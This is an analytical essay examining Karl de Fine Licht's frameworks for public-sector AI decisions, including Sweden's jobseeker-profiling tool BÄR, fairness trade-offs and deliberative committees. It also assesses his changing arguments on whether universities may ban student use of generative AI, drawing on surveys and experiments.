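The first reason concerns a network that the agency didn't have, and the agency can repeat the comparison if somebody builds it. The directive dates from June 2021, after BÄR had gone into use, so at most it could justify keeping the network. It is an assignment to promote public administration's ability to use AI, which hardly obliges an employment office to pick the less accurate of two models. The doubt about what counts as AI is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, where de Fine Licht lists "classic rule-based AI" among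 the technologies that participants should learn about. A decision tree fitted to past records is at least as good an example of AI.

A more general problem is that any option can escape dominance if the agency adds a criterion on which that option scores best, such as "is a neural network". The framework's opening step, in which the agency asks what a criterion is for, should prevent this. Presumably the government wants agencies to use AI because it expects better or cheaper services, and a model that predicts worse and explains less does not serve that aim. De Fine Licht could reply that obeying an elected government has democratic value in itself. It does, but the agency can also tell the government that the simpler tool works better.

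A stronger defence of the network would be that the 74 per cent model may not dominate it. To dominate, the model must be at least as good on every criterion, and de Fine Licht gives no figures for how it treats different groups or how reliable its stated probabilities are. On the evidence he does give, the model beats the network. He says that a proper use of the framework might have favoured the model but that the outcome would depend on deliberation, which would be unnecessary if the model does dominate.

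### When several options survive

Some conflicts remain after elimination. De Fine Licht's clearest example is the conflict between definitions of fairness. Mathematicians have proved that these definitions cannot all hold at once when groups differ in how often they find work, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 jobseekers in group A will find work without help, but only 30 of 100 in group B will. The tool labels some people "near" the job market. In both groups, three-quarters of those it labels find work, and it labels 80 per cent of those who will find work. In group A it labels 64 people, including 16 of the 40 who needed help, so 40 per cent of those who needed help miss out. In group B it labels 32 people, including 8 of the 70 who needed help, so about 11 per cent miss out. To equalise these error rates, the agency would have to give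 up one of the other two equalities.

Arbetsförmedlingen has in effect taken a position on this. It reported in 2023 that the new model's estimates mean the same thing on average for different groups, with some small deviations, and argued that this may help to avoid discrimination. That choice is reasonable, but somebody who cares more about equal error rates could reasonably have chosen differently.

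Philosophers call two options incommensurable when it is not determinately true that either is better or that they are equally good. De Fine Licht argues that an agency should not pick between such options at random, because it owes reasons to the people affected. Random choices can also go wrong over time. Suppose an agency uses a network that it cannot rank against a simple model. It switches to the simple model one year, and the next year it switches to a slightly worse version of the network, which it also cannot rank against the simple model. Each step looks permissible, but the agency ends up with a worse network than it started with.

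Following the philosophers Anders Herlitz and Karim Sadek, he proposes that the people concerned deliberate first and then vote. He adds six conditions for the deliberation:

- Publicity: the public can see the decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: participants rely on evidence and on principles that everyone has reason to accept, rather than on self-interest.
- Inclusion: everyone affected takes part or has representation, with a special effort to reach groups that are usually left out.
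- Fair cooperation: participants respect one another, look for common ground and get help with unfamiliar technology and styles of argument.
- Appeal and revision: people can challenge a decision, and the agency reconsiders it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- Enforcement: some body checks that the agency keeps to the other five.

The underlying idea is John Rawls's pure procedural justice, which holds that a fair procedure makes its outcome just when there is no independent standard for a just outcome. The employment service's leadership would appoint a committee of jobseekers from different groups, caseworkers, union and employer representatives, lawyers and technical experts. The committee would decide, for example, how to balance accuracy across groups and how uncertain a prediction must be before a human reviews it. Managers would turn its decisions into guidelines, and caseworkers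 would apply them and record their own reasoning. De Fine Licht notes that none of this existed when the agency introduced BÄR.

Participation could also improve the predictions. The Danish employment service found that the most predictive factor was how long jobseekers themselves expected to be unemployed, and a committee that included jobseekers might have thought to ask about this.

### Problems with the committee

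De Fine Licht's framework includes a committee with working groups, public hearings, an online platform, monthly reviews of overruled recommendations and quarterly reviews of the statistics. An agency the size of Arbetsförmedlingen can perhaps afford all this, but a small municipality that buys one program to sort housing applications cannot. The framework has strategic, tactical and operational versions, but these are for different levels of decision within an agency, not for agencies of different sizes. Several municipalities could share a committee, though it would then know less about each place.

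It also matters who selects the committee's members. If the committee votes, five caseworkers and two jobseekers may reach a different result from two caseworkers and five jobseekers, and pure procedural justice provides no independent standard for calling either result mistaken. The fairness of the result therefore depends mostly on the fairness of the selection, and de Fine Licht leaves the selection to the leadership of the agency whose tool is in question. He says that an agency should balance those who receive its services, those who pay for them and those who work there, but he does not say in what proportions.

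The procedure is also less pure than its name implies, because members must argue from the state's core values and the agency must record which values it regards as beyond compromise. A defender could say that the values set a range of acceptable outcomes and members use the procedure to choose among them. This works well for the choice between fairness measures, if the law permits both, but poorly for legality. If a neural network makes it impossible to give the clarifying justification that Swedish law requires, a committee has no authority to waive that requirement in exchange for two points of accuracy, however fairly it deliberates. The rules of argument also favor some of these values over others. De Fine Licht says that members must appeal to values like democracy and legality, not merely efficiency, although efficiency is on the same official list.

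In 2020 he and Jenny de Fine Licht wanted to shelter officials' deliberations, but in 2025 he wants the committee's deliberations documented and the minutes published, with press briefings on major decisions. His publicity condition, as he first states it, requires only transparency in rationale, whereas publishing the minutes would also provide transparency in process. He cites the 2020 paper in support of his conditions without discussing its case for sheltering deliberations.

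The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. The earlier one was a default for winning acceptance, and the later one is mainly about what makes a decision justified. But the earlier argument was partly about the quality of deliberation. If it was right, publicity will tend to undermine fair cooperation, which depends on people being willing to compromise. A jobseekers' representative who accepts a compromise in published minutes may have to answer for it to other jobseekers. The committee could discuss difficult questions in private and publish full reasons afterwards, which would fit both papers better than the arrangement he describes.

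BÄR's history gives some support to a more modest approach. After ordinary reviews found faults, the agency changed the model and gave caseworkers the last word, without a committee of this kind. De Fine Licht's sixth condition may therefore matter more than its place at the end of the list suggests. He presents his framework as a complement to the European Union's AI Act, which will impose some duties of this sort from outside. As The National Law Review reported in July 2026, an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

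### Putting numbers on harm and benefit

To make more of these comparisons explicit, de Fine Licht and Anna Folland, his co-author on social sustainability, set out a five-step framework in *AI in Public Decision-Making* (2025). It combines the weighing of harms and benefits with technical criteria and the procedure for value conflicts. They define a harm as an event that negatively affects a person's well-being, and a benefit as one that positively affects it. They propose to measure well-being with three existing questionnaires, which cover mood, satisfaction with life, and purpose and growth.

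They hold that the reason against causing a harm is stronger than the reason to provide a benefit of the same size. A coefficient expresses how much stronger. If it is 1.5, a harm of 4 points counts as 6 and outweighs a benefit of 5. They adjusted the coefficient until it gave consistent results across standard philosophical examples. It therefore reflects intuitions about those examples and may not carry over to points on a mood questionnaire.

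Whether a decision counts as a harm also depends on what it is compared with. If BÄR refuses a jobseeker a place, she is worse off than if she had got it but no worse off than if the programme had never existed. The refusal is a harm on the first comparison, so the coefficient applies, but only a missing benefit on the second. De Fine Licht and Folland explain that one common account defines harm by what would otherwise have happened, but for a public programme that is often what is in dispute. They also give less weight to harm that would have occurred anyway, for example where predictive policing continues existing levels of surveillance. An agency could use this to excuse a tool that merely repeats the unfairness of the officials it replaces.

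Their worked example combines two Dutch affairs that are easy to confuse. SyRI was a system that linked data from different public bodies to flag people who might be committing welfare or tax fraud. A court in The Hague stopped it in February 2020 because the law behind it did not sufficiently protect private life. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay large sums. Its own risk model gave people higher scores if they were not Dutch citizens. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The tax authority's model was separate from SyRI, so the court's ruling did not cover it and the parents' debts are not evidence of what SyRI did.

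De Fine Licht and Folland present the case as an illustration rather than a validation, and suggest ways to test the framework empirically. Scoring a scandal is fairly easy once the outcome is known. A more informative test would have several officials separately score a planned system before its launch, then check how far they agree and compare their scores with what happens to the people affected.

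## When may a university ban students from using generative AI?

De Fine Licht has also applied his interest in agreed procedures to universities, which since late 2022 have had to decide what students may do with generative AI (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request). De Fine Licht (2024), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, defended the banning approach, under which a university prohibits or strongly discourages student use. He cites a study of 116 American research universities, in which 63 per cent encouraged use and 27 per cent discouraged or limited it.

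He attaches two conditions. Faculty, students and administration must together support the ban after a reasonable process, and the university must not be well-resourced. The argument itself has four premises:

- P1: A university has strong moral reasons not to harm its students' learning and well-being needlessly.
- P2: It has strong moral reasons not to take part in, or contribute directly to, morally bad processes or outcomes.
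- P3: If it lets students use generative AI without restrictions, their learning and well-being suffer needlessly.
- P4: If it lets students use generative AI, it contributes to morally bad processes and outcomes.

De Fine Licht concludes that universities have strong moral reasons not to allow students to use generative AI. Premises P1 and P2 are fairly uncontroversial. He supports them with universities' mission statements and the point that, on most moral theories, everyone has some reason to avoid doing wrong.

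### Harm to students

Most of his case for P3 is about teachers, because students need guidance from somebody who knows the tools. Training staff would require a course and time to take it, and de Fine Licht says that few universities provide either. Some experts recommend spending ten hours with each new tool, but he thinks this gives only a feel for it and that teaching others takes much more. Training still seems to be scarce. In a survey by an education software company, 41 per cent of college instructors had received no formal training in AI (Spitalniak, 2026, *90% of students use AI in the classroom, Instructure poll finds*).

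He also expects shallow learning, because a student who has a program summarise her reading and analyse her lab data may finish the assignment without learning what it was meant to teach. She may also stop working with other students. He points to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The number of questions dropped significantly in countries where people could use generative AI, but not in Russia or China. He argues that a rich university would have these problems too, because nobody yet had good evidence on how to teach with the tools.

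On well-being, de Fine Licht says a ban would save students the cost of AI subscriptions and relieve those who are stressed about not knowing what the rules allow. But any clear rule would relieve that stress, and a ban may make students worry about being falsely accused. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) quotes a British student who has never used AI for an assignment but constantly worries that a detector will flag her work.

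### Harm to others, and to privacy

P4 rests on privacy, energy and labour. De Fine Licht argues that students can't give informed consent to sharing their data because they have little idea what a company could infer from it. They also share more if they use a chatbot as a study partner or a coach for job interviews. If the university buys no licences, students will use free versions and give up their data in exchange, and the poorest students are the most likely to do so. He lists privacy among the reasons that apply even to rich universities, but a rich university could remove much of the problem by buying licences that protect data.

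The arguments from energy and exploited labour apply to rich and poor universities alike. Training and running large models takes a great deal of electricity, and many universities have promised to reduce their effect on the climate. Companies also paid workers very little to deal with offensive material while developing the models. De Fine Licht admits that such exploitation is not unique to AI, since computers and phones also depend on exploitative mining and manufacturing.

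He places these workers in Nigeria (in 2025 he wrote "Nigeria and Kenya"), but the August 2023 Guardian report he cites is about moderators in Kenya who worked for Sama, an outsourcing company. The mistake doesn't affect the moral argument. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* with a reporter who investigated Sama, its employees read snippets of text for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and sorted them by type, including violence and sexual abuse, and they called the work traumatic.

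De Fine Licht rejects the common argument that universities should ban generative AI because some students can afford better tools than others. He says students already pay for textbooks and computers, so a few software licences are not an unfair expense. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his case, because if students can afford licences, a ban does little for their finances and they don't need to trade their data for free versions.

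### Why not allow some uses?

P3 is about unrestricted use, but the conclusion is against allowing any use. A university could accept P3 and still let students use AI to explain a difficult passage but not to write an essay.

De Fine Licht considers a partial ban, which would allow only approved uses, when he discusses energy. He thinks students who have become familiar with such convenient tools are unlikely to keep to the approved uses. If so, it is unclear why they would keep to a full ban. He could reply that students obey rules they helped to make, but they could help to make a partial ban too.

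Some evidence suggests that students draw such lines themselves. In the University of Gothenburg's *Exploring the use of genAI applications in higher education* (2025), students reported avoiding generative AI for writing essays and reports, though many used it to read and understand course materials. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 61 per cent of British undergraduates had used AI to explain concepts when preparing assessed work, but only 12 per cent had put AI-generated text directly into it. These are self-reports, and the 12 per cent was up from 3 per cent two years earlier, so de Fine Licht's worry has some basis. But most students who use the tools still say they do not hand in the output.

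### His replies to objections

Some argue that students will need generative AI in their future jobs. De Fine Licht replies that universities can start teaching it when it becomes important, and that many promising technologies, such as self-driving cars, have arrived more slowly than expected. Others argue that universities should not make a rule they can't enforce. He answers that universities already forbid ghostwritten essays, which are also hard to detect, and that some students who cheat with AI give themselves away with invented references.

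A related objection is that students who break the ban will get better grades than those who obey it. De Fine Licht thought the evidence for this advantage was mixed. One study found that programmers worked about 55 per cent faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, but he reports that another found the quality of the code was about 50 per cent lower. These studies tested tools from 2022 and 2023, and his reply gets weaker as the tools improve.

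He thinks the strongest objection concerns faculty time. If students may not use AI, teachers have less reason to learn about it, which makes it harder for them to design courses that prevent cheating. He answers that straightforward methods exist, including oral and supervised exams, and that students who support a ban will cheat less. But these methods also take time. Twenty-minute oral exams for 200 students would take about 67 hours, and his argument is meant for universities that cannot spare their teachers for a course on AI.

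### The 2025 critique

A year later, de Fine Licht (2025) criticised his own case in *Rethinking the Ethics of GenAI in Higher Education*. He asks whether a single university acts wrongly by letting students use generative AI, regardless of whether the students act wrongly by using it. He distinguishes two kinds of argument that it does. Difference-making arguments rest on the claim that the university's own policy increases some harm, while non-difference-making arguments rest on the claim that the university should not take part in a harmful practice even if its withdrawal would change nothing.

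De Fine Licht thinks the difference-making argument from climate fails because companies train general models for the whole world and would do so whatever one university decided. He puts the electricity for training GPT-4 at about 50 gigawatt-hours and equates this with the annual use of 2,000 American households, in a country with about 145 million housing units. The average American household uses between 10 and 11 megawatt-hours a year, so the right figure is nearer 5,000 households, which is still a tiny share.

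De Fine Licht anticipates an objection from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If each of many torturers adds an imperceptible amount of pain, the victim still suffers terribly, so it is a mistake to ignore an act because its own effect is too small to notice. De Fine Licht replies that one university's effect on the climate is practically zero, even counting the added risk of harm, but each of Parfit's torturers could make the same defense. It would be better to compare the small harm with the small benefit, by asking whether what a student learns in an hour with a chatbot is worth the electricity.

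He also cites an estimate that AI can produce text or images with 130 to 2,900 times less carbon than human labour. This comparison is of little use when the human is a student, because the emissions from heating her room continue while the AI writes, and she was supposed to learn by writing.

He makes similar points about labour. One university's refusal won't improve conditions for the workers, but universities acting together might, because AI companies want them as customers and want to hire their graduates. He allows that student use may affect water consumption, since data centres need water for cooling, but a ban would help only if it reduced that use. On privacy, he recommends that universities provide licensed tools and teach students about the risks. A ban may lead students to use AI secretly, and those with little money are least able to pay for tools that protect their data.

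De Fine Licht objects to the non-difference-making arguments on the grounds that exploitation is not essential to AI, since companies could treat workers better. He adds that a university could use tools built on openly available models, which are further removed from the original wrong. His main objection is a reductio ad absurdum, which rejects a principle because it leads to an absurd result. If a university must ban whatever involves exploitation or environmental damage, it must also ban computers, and then it can't function.

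The reductio works only against an absolute rule. The argument he criticises concludes that a university has a strong pro tanto reason for restriction, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh. Somebody who accepts it can say that there is also such a reason against computers, but that it is outweighed because universities can't do without them, whereas they could do without chatbots in 2021.

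De Fine Licht puts the conclusion more bluntly in *Should Universities Restrict Generative AI?*, a post about the paper on the blog Justice Everywhere. He writes that blanket bans "often achieve little" and may create new harms, and that even a ban by every university might not change how companies develop generative AI. But if companies would hardly notice losing every university, they have less reason to listen when universities ask for better wages for data workers.

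### Did he change his mind?

De Fine Licht changed his position on P4. In 2024 he noted that the argument from exploitation also applies to computers, but replied that the difficulty of doing right in one area does not make it acceptable to do wrong in another. In 2025 he made the same comparison his main objection. He also used to expect that students who had taken part in the decision would obey a ban, but he now emphasises that they may use the tools in secret.

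He may not have given up the conclusion that some bans are justified. He had defended them only at universities that lack resources and where everyone supports the ban, and the 2025 paper doesn't discuss such a university. Its alternative to a ban requires licences, trained teachers and pressure on companies, and he concedes that many universities are likely to fall short. A poor university whose students and teachers want a ban could therefore still appeal to his 2024 argument about learning. He has abandoned most of the moral case against generative AI and no longer recommends bans in general, but he has not shown that they are never justified.

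### Are the tools everywhere?

In 2024, de Fine Licht wrote that a ban would become unfair if generative AI became part of everything people do and students used it constantly. Students would then find a ban extremely hard to obey, and it would be unreasonable to ask them to. He thought this had not happened, and that it might never happen because companies might not find a way to make the tools profitable.

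Use has grown quickly since then. Freeman's *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (2025) reported that the share of British undergraduates using generative AI for assessments had risen from 53 to 88 per cent in a year. Stephenson and Armstrong put it at 94 per cent in December 2025, in a survey of 1,054 full-time undergraduates. In the United States, Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026) reports on an October 2025 survey of 3,801 students from an opt-in panel. Of these students, 57 per cent used AI for coursework at least weekly and about a fifth used it daily, although 42 per cent said their school discouraged it and 11 per cent said their school prohibited it. Price's *Most College Students Use AI Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies* (2026) reports that only 13 per cent never used it.

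These figures show that most students use AI, but de Fine Licht's test is about how hard it would be to stop. Someone who uses a chatbot once a week could probably give it up. Bans also seem to deter some people. In the British survey, 21 per cent of students said that a ban or discouragement made them less likely to use AI, and Gallup found that school policy was the second most common reason for avoiding it. But search engines now put AI-written answers above their links, so a student can hardly avoid generative AI altogether. A ban on all use is therefore already unfair by his test, or close to it. A ban on using AI in a particular exam or essay passes the test, because a student can obey it by closing a program for a few hours.

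### What happens to learning

In 2024 and 2025, de Fine Licht had little direct evidence on whether generative AI harms learning. Beale (2025), in *Adapting University Policies for Generative AI*, also said that evidence that it reduces understanding was scarce. Beale describes a controlled study in which trainee teachers who received AI feedback justified their decisions better but did not make more accurate ones.

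*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, bears directly on P3. In this field experiment, nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their usual materials. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and the one that gave hints raised them by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the one that gave hints scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

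Stephenson and Armstrong describe a similar pattern in a study of medical students who diagnosed virtual patients. Students with both AI support and lecturer feedback did best. Those with AI alone scored lowest of the four groups and were the most confident. Stephenson and Armstrong give no scores or group sizes, so this is weaker evidence than the Turkish experiment.

Both studies support P3 as he worded it, since unrestricted use did harm. They also weaken the inference from P3 to a ban, because students with a restricted tool or a teacher's feedback did not suffer the same harm. But designing such a tool and giving feedback take money and trained staff, so a university that lacks either may be left with unrestricted use. These results make his condition about resources more plausible than it was when he proposed it.

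His 2025 advice to teach responsible use has a related problem. In an article for the European University Association, Andrew Ellis and Sarah Dégallier Rochat argue that students can't follow such advice because it assumes expertise they are still acquiring. A first-year student who doesn't know the subject will have trouble spotting a plausible error. Ellis and Dégallier Rochat want teachers to decide which tasks students must do without AI and to explain why. Their approach neither bans AI generally nor permits it generally, and it fits the experiments better than either of de Fine Licht's positions.

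### Who has to agree

De Fine Licht's view of how universities should decide has changed less than his view of bans. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Higher Education* (2023), he left open whether universities should allow the tools and proposed a process for deciding. Teachers and students would first help draft the rules, under norms of respectful and reasoned discussion. The university would then explain its decision, including the best arguments against it, preferably in person. Finally, it would compensate the losing side. If it banned the tools, for example, teachers who favour AI could get time and part of the curriculum to experiment with it. A year later, he doubted that limited exceptions of this kind would stay limited.

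He cites his 2020 paper with Jenny de Fine Licht here, and the aim is again perceived legitimacy. In that paper, the public mainly receives reasons, whereas in the 2024 argument students and teachers help make the decision, as jobseekers would on the committee he later proposed for the employment service. Their agreement is supposed to help justify the ban as well as make people accept it. He says that if those affected have decided against the tools, the known risks should count for more than the imagined benefits.

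Few universities are likely to get that agreement. College Board (2026) found near-universal concern among more than 3,000 American faculty that student use of AI undermines original writing and critical thinking. But only 18 per cent of students in a survey reported in eWeek's *85% of Students Now Use AI, Calling It a '24/7 Tutor'* supported classroom bans. De Fine Licht recognised in 2024 that many universities probably have people who favour the tools, and said it was unclear whether a university should therefore permit them.

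Student agreement to a ban is also temporary, because most of those who vote for it will graduate within a few years and the ban will then apply to students who never had a say. His 2023 guidelines call for regular revision in response to feedback from students and teachers, which would give each new group of students a chance to reopen the question.
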